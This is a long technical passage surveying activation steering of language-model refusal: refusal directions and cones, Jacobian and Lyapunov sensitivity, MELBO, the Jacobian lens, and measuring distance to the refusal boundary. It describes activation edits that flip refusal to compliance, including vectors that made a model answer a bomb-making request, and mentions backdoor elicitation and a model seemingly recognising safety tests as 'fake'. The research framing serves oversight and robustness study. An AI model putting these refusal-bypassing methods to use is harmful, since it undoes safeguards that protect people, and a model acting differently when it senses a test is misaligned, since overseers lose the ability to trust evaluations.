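If s and all the tₖ are at right angles to each other, the cosine between any two category directions is c². If that cosine is 0.5, the two directions are 60 degrees apart and c is about 0.71, so each direction has about 71% of its length along s. If the refusal margin depends only on s, equal pushes along either direction raise it by the same amount, and different values of c would account for different sensitivities. The tₖ can still affect other things, such as the wording of the refusal.

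The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the "person" direction, the reason given in every refusal was that the model lacked the ability to do what was asked. Along the "incomplete requests" direction, the reason in 76% of refusals was that the request was unclear, and along the "crimes" direction, the reason in 88% was that it was harmful or unethical. The pattern was less consistent in Llama-3-8B, where safety refusals were the most common type along the "person" direction, at 48%. In Qwen-7B, steering along the "incomplete requests" direction produced hardly any extra refusals, so the directions act only approximately as a single control over refusal.

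The same reasoning applies to cones. Suppose a refusal margin is the sum of five coordinates at right angles to each other. Raising any one of them, or several in any proportion, raises the margin, so these directions form a five-dimensional cone. The margin is still a single number, and it rises fastest along one direction, which combines all five coordinates equally. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't show that a model makes five separate decisions, because several signals can contribute to a single decision.

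Removing directions has less straightforward results than adding them. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were unclear, required abilities the models lacked or treated the models as people. This makes sense if several signals contribute to refusal, because strongly increasing any one of them can cause a refusal, while removing one leaves the others in place.

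Joad and colleagues also looked for shared parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered benign ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all eleven categories. Lists this long may overlap partly because they include features that barely distinguish the two groups. Steering gave stronger evidence. Steering with an average of only ten top features produced refusals, while ten random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

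### How often steering goes the wrong way

Refusal is an unusually favourable case. Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards 36 different behaviours, using 250 examples to compute each vector and 500 to test it. They measured how steering changed the margin between the answer that matched the behaviour and the one that did not. On average, the margin moved in the intended direction, but it moved the wrong way for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

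Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and answers already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 across formats, and no format was clearly more reliable. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can evidently work about equally well on average, as the refusal directions do.

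Properties of the activations predicted steering success better. Each training example has a difference vector, which is the difference between its activation with the matching answer and its activation with the other answer. Steering worked better both when these vectors pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the difference of means. These experiments used a single model from 2023, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that measures of separation also predicted steering success across several model families. An experimenter can therefore discard some poor candidates before generating any text.

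A direction that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian was closely aligned with the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost at right angles to it. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English prompts. The Bashkir refusal signal was strongest around layers 35 to 40, so an experimenter who looked only at layer 30 might wrongly conclude that it did not exist. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a chain of thought can also disrupt simple steering of refusal.

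Directions can be transferred between models, but with uneven results. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of their three models, then used the maps to carry directions from one model to another. Probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 transfers, the difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the probe kept of its accuracy, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. So a monitor that detects a property might transfer to a new model more easily than a vector that controls it.

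### Effects through pathways the model does not normally use

A direction can pass the adding test and outperform random vectors, yet work through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explained how this can happen with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first varies between prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the output, but it stays at 0 on real prompts, so its pathway is dormant. Prompt P has activation (1, 0) and prompt Q has (−1, 0). An experimenter replaces Q's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with P's. This adds (1, 1) to Q's activation, giving (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Copying P's whole activation into Q would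 have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

The 2023 experiments found an effect like this in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching one direction within an MLP layer reduced a difference between two logits by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. A part should not normally have a much larger effect than the whole, so the comparison is a useful warning sign. It isn't conclusive, because a direction in the residual stream that the original experiments judged faithful also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. Limiting the size of the edit does not remove the problem. In the example above, the edit has a length of 1.41, less than the natural distance of 2 between the two prompts.

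A difference of means is less prone to this problem than a direction found by optimisation, because a coordinate that stays constant on real prompts contributes nothing to it. The search used by Wollschläger and colleagues lacks this protection, but they checked one of their directions and found that changing the prompt alone could alter how strongly it appeared in the activations. A large enough push along a difference of means can still put a model in an unusual state.

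Steering a model along a refusal direction can make it refuse a harmless request, seemingly without treating the request as harmful. This is not how it would normally come to refuse a dangerous one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". However, "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might have favoured that word directly, whatever the model's assessment of harm.

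## Finding candidate directions from sensitivity alone

With labelled examples, an overseer can find directions only for behaviours that someone has thought to label. The overseer may also want to find boundaries that nobody has anticipated, such as the boundary of a hidden behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. One approach is to ignore behaviour at first and look for the small pushes that most change the activations in the model's later layers. In the toy network with two basins, this search would pick out the direction x near the boundary.

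### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

Let F be the function that turns an activation h at one layer into the activation at a later layer, with the prompt held fixed. The Jacobian J is the matrix of its derivatives. Its entry Jᵢⱼ = ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ is the rate at which coordinate i of the later activation changes as coordinate j of the earlier one changes. For a small push δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

In a transformer, attention also carries the perturbation to later token positions, so the experimenter has to choose whether to measure its effect at one position or several.

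Any matrix has a singular value decomposition:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular directions at the earlier layer, and u₁, u₂, … are the corresponding directions at the later layer. A small push along vᵢ produces a change along uᵢ, multiplied by the singular value σᵢ. The singular values run from largest to smallest, so a small push grows most along v₁, by a factor of σ₁.

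The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over L layers is the logarithm of that factor divided by the number of layers:

λ = (1/L) ln σ₁

An exponent of 0.1 over 30 layers means that a small difference along v₁ grows about 20 times. If the exponent is negative, small differences shrink in every direction. (The same formula works with generated tokens as the steps instead of layers.)

For the toy network, the Jacobian over twelve layers gives these values.

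| Start | Growth along x | Growth along y | Exponent | Most sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 130 | 0.00024 | 0.41 | x |
| x = 0.01 | 34.5 | 0.00024 | 0.30 | x |
| x = 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.00024 | −0.69 | y |

The exponent is highest on the boundary and falls off quickly on either side. At x = 0.1, the most sensitive direction is y, which has no influence on the result. Every point has a most sensitive direction v₁, even where nothing is unstable, so v₁ means little without σ₁.

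### Power iteration

Building J for an activation with 4,096 coordinates takes thousands of passes through the layers. Power iteration finds v₁ without building it:

1. Choose a random unit vector v.
2. Run the layers on h + εv and on h − εv for a small ε, subtract the second result from the first and divide by 2ε. The answer, w, is approximately Jv.
3. Treat w as a constant and backpropagate from w · F(h) to h, which gives Jᵀw.
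4. Rescale Jᵀw to length one, call it v and return to step 2.

This works because each round multiplies the part of v along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the part along v₁ grows relative to the others. If σ₁ is twice σ₂, five rounds shrink the part along v₂ about 1,000-fold relative to the part along v₁. If σ₂ is 95% of σ₁, they shrink it by only 40%. Farid warns of this problem in a related calculation on the curvature of the training loss, where several of the largest values were close together, so power iteration could underestimate the top one.

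*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) used five rounds to find the first direction in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and then two rounds at each later step, starting from the previous step's direction. An experimenter can also compute many directions together. *FishBack* (2026), which steers transformers, kept 50 directions using compute equal to about 280 partial forward passes.

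### Where high exponents traced a class boundary

Storm and colleagues found the link between exponents and boundaries in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers without attention. In their simplest task, the networks had to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. After training on most of a set of 40,000 points, they were right at least 98% of the time.

In narrow, deep networks, the points with the highest exponents formed a ridge along the circle. The direction v₁ ran across the ridge, from one class towards the other. The second singular value was below 1 and shrank as Storm and colleagues added layers, so only one direction was unstable. This makes sensitivity an attractive way to look for boundaries.

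The total growth on the ridge levelled off in the deepest networks. Training requires the output to change by about 1 between neighbouring points of different classes, and no more than that. The ridge was therefore higher where the training points lay closer together. If language models behave similarly, a high exponent may partly reflect how finely the training data distinguished two cases, so comparing ridge heights between behaviours would be risky.

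For handwritten digits, Storm and colleagues used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each, which classified 98.88% of images correctly. Exponents were small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and larger between clusters. The network also misclassified images with larger exponents more often, and ten networks trained from different starting weights were less certain about them. The ridge on the adversarial path from a 9 to a 4 suggests that the pattern extends to altered images outside the training data.

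The ridges faded in wide networks because σ₁ approached the same value for every input. Storm and colleagues' explanation is that a wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that a flat surface at the output can separate them, even if the hidden layers have learned nothing. They tested this by giving two hidden layers random weights and training only the output weights, and the error fell as the layers became wider. Such a network has a boundary, but its hidden layers don't amplify differences across it.

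Language models are also wide, so they might lack ridges for the same reason. However, the theory describes very wide networks of fixed depth whose hidden layers hardly need training, which is a poor description of a language model. The experiments can't settle the matter either because, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) points out, this line of work had used networks at most 256 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. Measuring sensitivity all the way to the output is a sensible precaution, since an exponent measured between two hidden layers would miss a boundary that only the final step creates.

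Farid measured exponents in Pythia, a family of language models, at different stages of training. As training progressed, each layer stretched small differences more, but the directions that successive layers stretched became less aligned. Suppose one layer doubles differences along x and the next doubles them along y. Then no difference grows by more than a factor of 2 over the two layers, although multiplying the layers' separate factors would suggest 4. An experimenter therefore needs the Jacobian of the whole stack. Farid studied the effect of training, so it remains unknown from these measurements whether exponents rise near a behavioural boundary.

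### Training a network to have lower exponents

If large exponents make a classifier easy to attack, one could try to reduce them during training. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) tests this on networks whose depth is a continuous time variable running from 0 to 10. The task was to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. The training loss included a penalty for exponents above 0.05.

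Applying the penalty over the whole time span lowered the exponents almost everywhere but hardly changed the boundary or the confidence levels around it, because the output layer compensated for the weaker stretching. Applying it only from time 0 to 2 removed part of the ridge and widened the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary. The network still classified the data accurately, and Kuehn and Wöhrer report that it became more robust to attack.

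The first result, though it comes from toy networks, shows that two networks can have nearly the same boundary and very different exponents. A lower exponent is therefore not enough to show that a model has become safer, particularly if its developer trained it to have one.

### MELBO and pushes of a fixed size

The Jacobian describes only very small pushes. If a model has plateaus, regions around natural activations in which pushes barely change the output, derivatives taken inside one may reveal little about what lies beyond its edge. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, searched with larger pushes. Their method, MELBO, adds a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer and adjusts its direction by gradient ascent. In its simplest form, it maximises

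Σₜ ‖hₜ(θ) − hₜ(0)‖²

where hₜ is the activation at token t in a later layer. For a very small R, the best θ points along v₁. A larger R lets the search respond to thresholds that a derivative would miss. To get a variety of vectors, Mack started from different random vectors and could also require each new one to be at right angles to the earlier ones.

If R is too small, little happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts Mack tried, a range in between gave fluent but different responses. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored each R by how similar the steered responses were to each other in meaning. The score peaked at an R of 0.7 and dropped sharply on both sides.

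The main experiment used Qwen-14B-Chat and a single request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refused. Mack trained 32 vectors at right angles to each other. Most of them only made the model reword its refusal. Mack singled out four as interesting:

- Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other.
- Two made it give real-world answers, and these also worked on other dangerous requests. Subtracting one of them made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

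Random vectors of the same length changed the wording at most. Optimisation therefore found effects that random vectors did not produce, but most of the vectors chosen for their large effect on later layers still left the decision to refuse unchanged.

MELBO also found behaviours unrelated to refusal. A vector trained on one arithmetic prompt raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Other vectors triggered backdoors, hidden behaviours that Mack had trained into the model, although the method missed some subtler ones. Readers of *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* objected that an optimised vector may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. The backdoor result partly answers this objection, because the search recovered real behaviours without using any information about them. However, we can't assume that every vector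 it finds corresponds to a real behaviour.

### Does the extra search help?

One reader asked Mack whether the top singular vector of the Jacobian J would work just as well. Mack had not tried it directly, but had tried the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix on a small Qwen model. They had no interesting effect at any vector length. For the objective above, that matrix at θ = 0 is 2JᵀJ, so its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J.

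*Deep Causal Transcoding*, a later paper by Mack, compares the methods more fully on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Each method learned 512 directions from 2 to 16 harmful instructions. Mack picked each method's best direction on a validation set and scored it on 100 other instructions by how far it raised the logit of "Sure" above that of "Sorry". The exact Jacobian did worst, an approximation using only 32 random combinations of the later coordinates did better, and a method similar to MELBO did best.

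Mack's explanation is that singular vectors have to be at right angles, while the directions a model uses probably don't. Suppose the later layers respond equally to two directions 60 degrees apart and produce a separate output for each. The top singular vector then lies midway between the two directions, and the second is at right angles to the first, so neither matches a direction the model uses. The fixed size of the push may also have helped. Mack chose it by lengthening random vectors until their real effects differed from the Jacobian's predictions by a set amount.

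The better method needed little more computation than the full Jacobian, about 5,120 backward passes compared with 4,096. It found more than 200 linearly independent directions that made the model comply. As with cones of refusal directions, this doesn't mean the model makes 200 separate decisions. The score was a first-token margin, so a direction could score well just by changing the opening word.

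### The Jacobian lens, and what averaging hides

All of these searches start from one prompt or a few. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic announced in July 2026, averages over many. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whatever the context. For each layer ℓ they computed

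J̄ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over token positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J̄ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens brought up words for things that the model had noticed but not mentioned, such as a bug in some code. During some safety tests it brought up "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions could expose harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. A label-free method can therefore lead to directions that matter for oversight.

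Averaging suits that purpose because it removes effects specific to one context, but those effects may matter most to someone looking for a boundary. If a push along some direction has a growth factor of 130 on 10 prompts near a boundary and close to zero on the other 990, the average is about 1.3. An unremarkable direction with a factor of 2 on every prompt would rank higher. Averaging can also cancel effects of opposite sign. If a push moves the later state by +5 on half the prompts and by −5 on the rest, the average is zero.

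Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, made this precise. For a unit direction v, they showed that

‖J̄v‖ = a × ρ(lag) × ρ(context)

In this formula, a is the average size of the response to a small push along v. The two ρ factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the response is, one across later token positions and the other across contexts. A direction can have a large a and still be almost absent from the lens if its effect depends on the context. In the example with +5 and −5, a is 5 and ρ(context) is 0. In four open language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed clearly from those of individual Jacobians, but Ostrow and colleagues tested the formula itself only on toy tasks.

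It is unclear how much the averaging hides in practice. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that a few directions dominated the Jacobians of single layers in Gemma-2-2B, and that the singular values followed similar patterns across samples. This suggests some shared structure, but samples can have similar singular values but different directions. Small differences between layers can also add up over the whole stack.

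Averaging JᵀJ instead of J avoids the cancellation, because squaring removes the signs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) did this for a physics model, over 8,000 recorded events. In the example with 10 sensitive prompts, the squared growth averages 169, which corresponds to a growth factor of 13, and the sensitive direction now ranks well above the dull one. The average still doesn't identify which prompts lie near the boundary, so the experimenter has to examine the Jacobians one prompt at a time to find them.

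### The most sensitive direction and the gradient of a margin

A push can change the later layers a great deal without affecting the decision. Let m be a margin, such as the log-odds of refusing, and let c be its gradient at the later layer, the direction in which the margin rises fastest there. By the chain rule, the gradient at the earlier layer is

g = Jᵀc = σ₁(u₁ · c)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ · c)v₂ + …

Each direction vᵢ contributes to the margin's gradient in proportion to its growth factor, σᵢ, and to how far its result, uᵢ, points along c. Suppose v₁ mainly controls wording, with σ₁ = 10 and u₁ · c = 0.01, and v₂ mainly controls the decision, with σ₂ = 2 and u₂ · c = 0.9. A small push along v₁ changes the later activation five times as much as an equal push along v₂, but it changes the margin by only 0.1 per unit of push, compared with 1.8 along v₂. If the other terms are negligible, the gradient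 is 87 degrees from v₁, the most sensitive direction.

Measuring sensitivity by changes in the model's output probabilities helps to some extent, because it discounts internal changes that never affect the output. *FishBack* and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) both take this approach. However, a switch from "I can't" to "I'm unable to" would still count as a large change.

Wording appears to dominate in at least one related calculation. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the non-linear parts of several models at their values for a given input and found that a few singular vectors accounted for most of the resulting matrix. Many of those with the largest singular values corresponded to likely next words. The matrix reproduces the model's output for that input but doesn't describe how the model responds to a push, so it is only indirect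 evidence about sensitivity.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested how sensitive directions affect behaviour. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, four behaviours including refusal, and three layers per model, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, they looked for the 15 directions along which the loss for a target token, such as "I" for refusal, curved most sharply. They used Lanczos iteration, a method related to power iteration, which took about 40 seconds per layer. The curvature depends largely on the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits, so these directions are closely related to the most sensitive ones.

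Azizi and colleagues then took a difference-of-means vector and steered with only the part that lay along the 15 sharp directions. Across conditions, the model favoured the opposite token on 53% to 100% of inputs. The score doesn't subtract the model's original preference, so the model may already have favoured that token on some of these inputs before steering. The results on longer responses are more convincing. Removing the sharp part improved steering in all 25 conditions tested, even though it made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Sensitive directions seem to have strong effects that vary from input to input, which makes them poorly suited to steering.

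The gradient of the margin is a more direct guide to a decision and takes only one backward pass. But any fault in the margin also affects its gradient, and because the gradient is purely local, it can mislead on a plateau. The experimenter also has to specify the behaviour first, since otherwise there is no margin to differentiate. When the behaviour is unknown, someone has to read the steered responses, as Mack did, to find out which directions changed more than the wording.

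## Measuring how far away the boundary is

The directional distance is the length of the shortest push along a chosen direction that reaches the boundary, where the margin is zero. An experimenter can measure it by running the model with larger and larger pushes. The nearest distance is the smallest directional distance over all directions, so it measures how fragile the behaviour is to the worst possible push. Nobody can try every direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so experimenters usually have to estimate the nearest distance from the margin's gradient.

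### Sweeping along one direction

The simplest procedure is a sweep, in which the experimenter lengthens the push in equal steps and records the outcome each time. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, swept two 8-billion-parameter models along difference-of-means refusal directions. They subtracted the direction on harmful requests to get compliance and added it on benign ones to get refusals. The table gives the median of the lowest whole-number dose that changed the outcome, for a direction computed from seven pooled safety datasets.

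| Requests | New outcome | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming (OR-Bench) | Refusal | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | Refusal | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | Refusal | 5 | 6 |
| Harmful (HarmBench) | Compliance | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful (StrongREJECT) | Compliance | 5 | 6.5 |

Harmless requests that sound dangerous flipped at lower doses than ordinary instructions, as expected if they start closer to the boundary. The doses are coarse, since a first flip at 1 means only that the crossing is somewhere between 0 and 1. They may also be slightly too low, because a prompt counted as flipped if any dose changed its label, and each dose tested was another chance for the judge to mislabel the response.

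A sweep needs an upper limit, because very strong pushes produce gibberish. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends stopping at the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) swept from 5% to 75% of the typical activation size in steps of 5%, and kept the highest strength with an incoherence score of at most 10%. In the experiments by Bodin and colleagues, the pooled direction produced degenerate text at some dose for 2–3% of prompts, but one badly chosen direction did so for 41%. If the outcome hasn't changed by the upper limit, the sweep gives only a lower bound on the distance.

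*Steerable by Design* (2026) set every push as a share of the activation's norm, because typical norms differed by a factor of more than 500 between the models it compared. Another possible unit is the distance between the two class means. In the vision-language model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had norms of about 244 to 391, while the mean activations for frightening and neutral scenes were only 33 to 59 apart. A push as long as the activation would have been about seven times that distance. The measured distance to the boundary also depends on which token positions are pushed. Bodin and colleagues pushed the last prompt token and every generated token, so their push sizes aren't comparable with distances measured by editing a single token.

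### Bisecting to the crossing

Bisection locates a crossing more precisely. The experimenter starts with one push that leaves the outcome unchanged and a larger one that changes it, tests the midpoint, and keeps whichever half still contains the change. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) used this method to find the steering strength that gives a chosen level of coherence. Its search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and stops when that is narrower than 0.01, after ten halvings. A sweep of the same precision would need about 1,000 runs.

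The method can miss a boundary if the outcome changes more than once along the line. In the toy network with two basins, a push of 1 from −0.5 leads to +1, but a push of 2.5 overshoots and leads back to −1. An experimenter who tested only 0 and 2.5 would find no change. A coarse sweep before the bisection makes this mistake less likely. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) used a sweep followed by bisection to make simulated players of economic games switch choices at a chosen point.

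Random variation causes a different problem, because one wrong test result permanently confines ordinary bisection to the wrong half of the range. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), responses at the same steering strength tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so the paper used probabilistic bisection. This method assigns a probability to every possible position of the crossing and always tests the median. If each result is right 70% of the time, a result puts 70% of the probability on one side of the median and leaves 30% on the other, so later results can correct a mistake.

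Test results become less reliable close to the crossing, where the outcomes are nearly evenly split, so each further gain in precision requires more samples. With 25 responses per test, sampling error can move the apparent crossing by several percent of the activation's norm, so there is little point in narrowing the interval much further than that. The first-token margin has no sampling error, so an experimenter can bisect on it and then check the region around the crossing with full responses.

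### Rotating at constant norm

A long push in a straight line also lengthens the activation. Finlayson and colleagues first tried straight lines and found the far ends hard to interpret. Many models normalise the activation before it enters each module. Once the push is much longer than the original activation, the modules receive almost the same input whatever the prompt and add almost the same vector c, so a block of layers roughly turns x into x + c.

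Rotation avoids this problem by keeping the norm fixed, and the experimenter can sweep or bisect the angle instead of the length. A push perpendicular to the activation, with a length of s times its norm, turns it by arctan(s), which is 5.7 degrees for a 10% push and 45 degrees for a 100% push. A perpendicular push always turns the activation by less than 90 degrees, whereas a rotation can turn it by up to 180 degrees.

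A model can remain usable after a large rotation of its activations. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations through a full circle in 10-degree steps. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly held up, although in some cases accuracy dropped in part of the circle. The method rotates within a chosen plane, so the result doesn't show that a model can tolerate large rotations in every direction.

### Estimating the nearest crossing

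Let m be the margin at activation h, and let g be its gradient there. For a small push δ,

m(h + δ) ≈ m(h) + g · δ

Take a push of length t along a unit vector u. The margin reaches zero when t = −m/(g · u). The product g · u is largest in size when u lies along g or directly against it, so the shortest push lies along that line and has length

d = |m| / ‖g‖

The first-order distance to the boundary, d, is measured along the line perpendicular to it. A candidate direction at an angle θ to that line crosses the boundary at a distance of d/cos θ. At 60 degrees, for example, the boundary appears twice as far away as it is.

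Suppose a model's refusal margin is 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance of refusing if there are only two outcomes. Suppose also that the margin's gradient has norm 0.5, and that the activation has norm 100 and 4,096 coordinates. Under a linear approximation, the nearest crossing is about 3/0.5 = 6 units away, or 6% of the activation's norm. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the gradient, so the crossing along it is about 6 × 64 = 384 units away. Half of all random directions need more than about 570 units. A push of 384 units would turn the activation by about 75 degrees and make it four times as long, which is too far to trust the linear approximation.

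A sweep along a difference of means generally overestimates the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, because the difference of means isn't usually parallel to the gradient. Bodin and colleagues proved that the difference of means does give the shortest route when the activations form a cloud with elliptical contours and the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to one of the cloud's axes. Real activations may satisfy neither condition.

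### Repeating the estimate with DeepFool

If the margin doesn't fall in a straight line, one step of length d won't land exactly on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, solved this problem for image classifiers by repeating the estimate:

1. Compute the margin m and its gradient g at the current point.
2. Move by −m g/‖g‖², which would reach the boundary if the margin were linear.
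3. Stop if the sign of the margin has changed, and otherwise return to step 1.
4. Multiply the total push by 1.02, because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it.

With more than two classes, DeepFool calculates the first-order distance to each competing class and steps towards the closest. An experimenter could likewise compare a refusing model's distances to partial and full compliance.

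To continue the example, suppose the margin after a move of t units against the gradient is 6e^(−t/12) − 3. It starts at 3 with a slope of −0.5, as before, but flattens as it falls. DeepFool's first step reaches t = 6, its second 8.11 and its third 8.316, close to the true crossing at 8.318.

DeepFool is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available at each point, so it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest push. A poor search can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. To change the labels assigned by GoogLeNet, an image classifier, DeepFool needed pushes averaging 0.19% of the image's norm. A one-step method needed 4.7%, about 25 times as much, partly because it used one push size for every image, chosen to fool 90% of them. Any push that changes the outcome sets an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but failing to find a shorter push doesn't prove that none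 exists.

### When a plateau hides the boundary

The first-order distance is too large on a plateau, because it divides by the gradient, which is small there. Suppose the margin after a push of t units is 3 tanh((6 − t)/2). This function stays near 3 for the first few units, falls steeply around t = 6 and levels off near −3. The table compares it with the two earlier cases.

| How the margin falls | Margin at start | Slope at start | First-order distance | True distance |
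|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 3.0 | −0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Quickly, then more slowly | 3.0 | −0.5 | 6 | 8.3 |
| From a plateau | 2.99 | −0.015 | 202 | 6 |

On the plateau, the first-order distance is 34 times too large. An overseer who relied on it would think the refusal very secure, although a push of 6% of the activation's norm undoes it. DeepFool has the same error. Its first step lands at 202, where the margin is negative, so it stops and reports a crossing at roughly twice the norm. Bisecting between 0 and 202 would correct the distance along that line, but the direction may still be wrong, because a tiny gradient inside the plateau may not point towards the closest part of its edge.

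An experimenter can reduce this risk by searching with pushes of a fixed size, as MELBO does, but with the margin as the target. If the search finds a push of 10 units that flips the outcome, the experimenter can search again with 8, and so on, starting from several random directions each time. This takes much more compute than calculating one gradient, and it may find pushes that work only through dormant pathways.

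### Random and worst-case pushes in image classifiers

The gap between 6 and 384 units follows a rule that researchers first tested on images. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that if a classifier's boundary is flat, a push in a random direction in d dimensions must be about √d times the nearest distance to cross it, though the constant varies a lot between random directions. The paper also found that an attacker who can choose the best push within a random subspace of m dimensions needs only about √(d/m) times the nearest distance. In the example above, choosing the best combination of 41 random directions, or 1% of the total, would reduce the distance to the boundary from 384 units to about 60. Searching for the best combination of a few dozen random directions is therefore a much stronger test than trying the same directions one at a time.

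The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, with subspaces as small as 1% of the dimensions. The theory extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is low enough. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, so a small ball means a sharp bend. With 41 directions and a nearest distance of 6, their condition requires a ball radius of at least 3,000 units, 30 times the activation's norm in the example. For a single random direction, the required radius is over 120,000 units. In two-dimensional slices of real classifiers, the boundaries were nearly straight except where the borders of different classes met.

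In 2017, the same research group reported that boundaries near natural images curve noticeably in only a few directions and are almost flat in the rest. It also found universal perturbations, each a small pattern that changes a classifier's label for most images. If the boundaries near different images have similar orientations, the same perturbation can cross many of them.

Theorists also argued that close boundaries are hard to avoid in high dimensions. Suppose activations were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 100 in 4,096 dimensions, and the model misbehaved on 1% of the sphere. Whatever the shape of this bad region, at least half of all activations would be within about 3.6 units of it, or 2 degrees of rotation, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. In five dimensions, the same argument shows only that at least half would be within 62 degrees.

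### Evidence from language models

The number of dimensions that language models actually use therefore matters. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) found that random changes to prompts substantially affected performance even when they preserved meaning, which seemed to contradict the theory for high dimensions. Its explanation was that the features for each task varied mainly along 4 or 5 principal components. If that is typical, natural activations don't fill a high-dimensional sphere, and the argument that close boundaries are unavoidable is much weaker. An edit can still push an activation in any of the 4,096 dimensions, so the √d rule for random pushes may still hold.

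Worst-case changes also affect language models more than random changes do, but the evidence so far is indirect. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared token substitutions chosen by an attack with random substitutions at the same positions. The attack disrupted the output more in all six models tested, whether it changed 5% or 30% of the tokens. These substitutions changed the prompt, so the result doesn't measure the distance to a boundary in activation space.

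*A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) measured the effect of pushing the internal state of a small recurrent network that follows commands in a grid world. The worst push of length 0.5 moved the output by 0.840, while random pushes of that length moved it by 0.095 on average. The ratio is 8.8, close to the square root of the network's 64 dimensions, which is 8. This is expected because the output was a linear function of the state and depended almost entirely on one direction.

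The gap was much smaller in an older experiment on GPT-2. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) pushed activations with a norm of about 56 in steps of 0.5. The final layer changed fastest after about 41 steps (37% of the norm) when the push was towards another real activation, and after about 52 steps (47%) when it was towards a random point drawn to match the real activations' mean and covariance. The ratio is only 1.3. Neither group matches the extremes in the theory, because the directions towards real activations weren't chosen to be the worst ones and the random points shared some of the real activations' statistics. Still, the experiment suggests that a plausible direction may be only slightly more effective than a well-matched random one.

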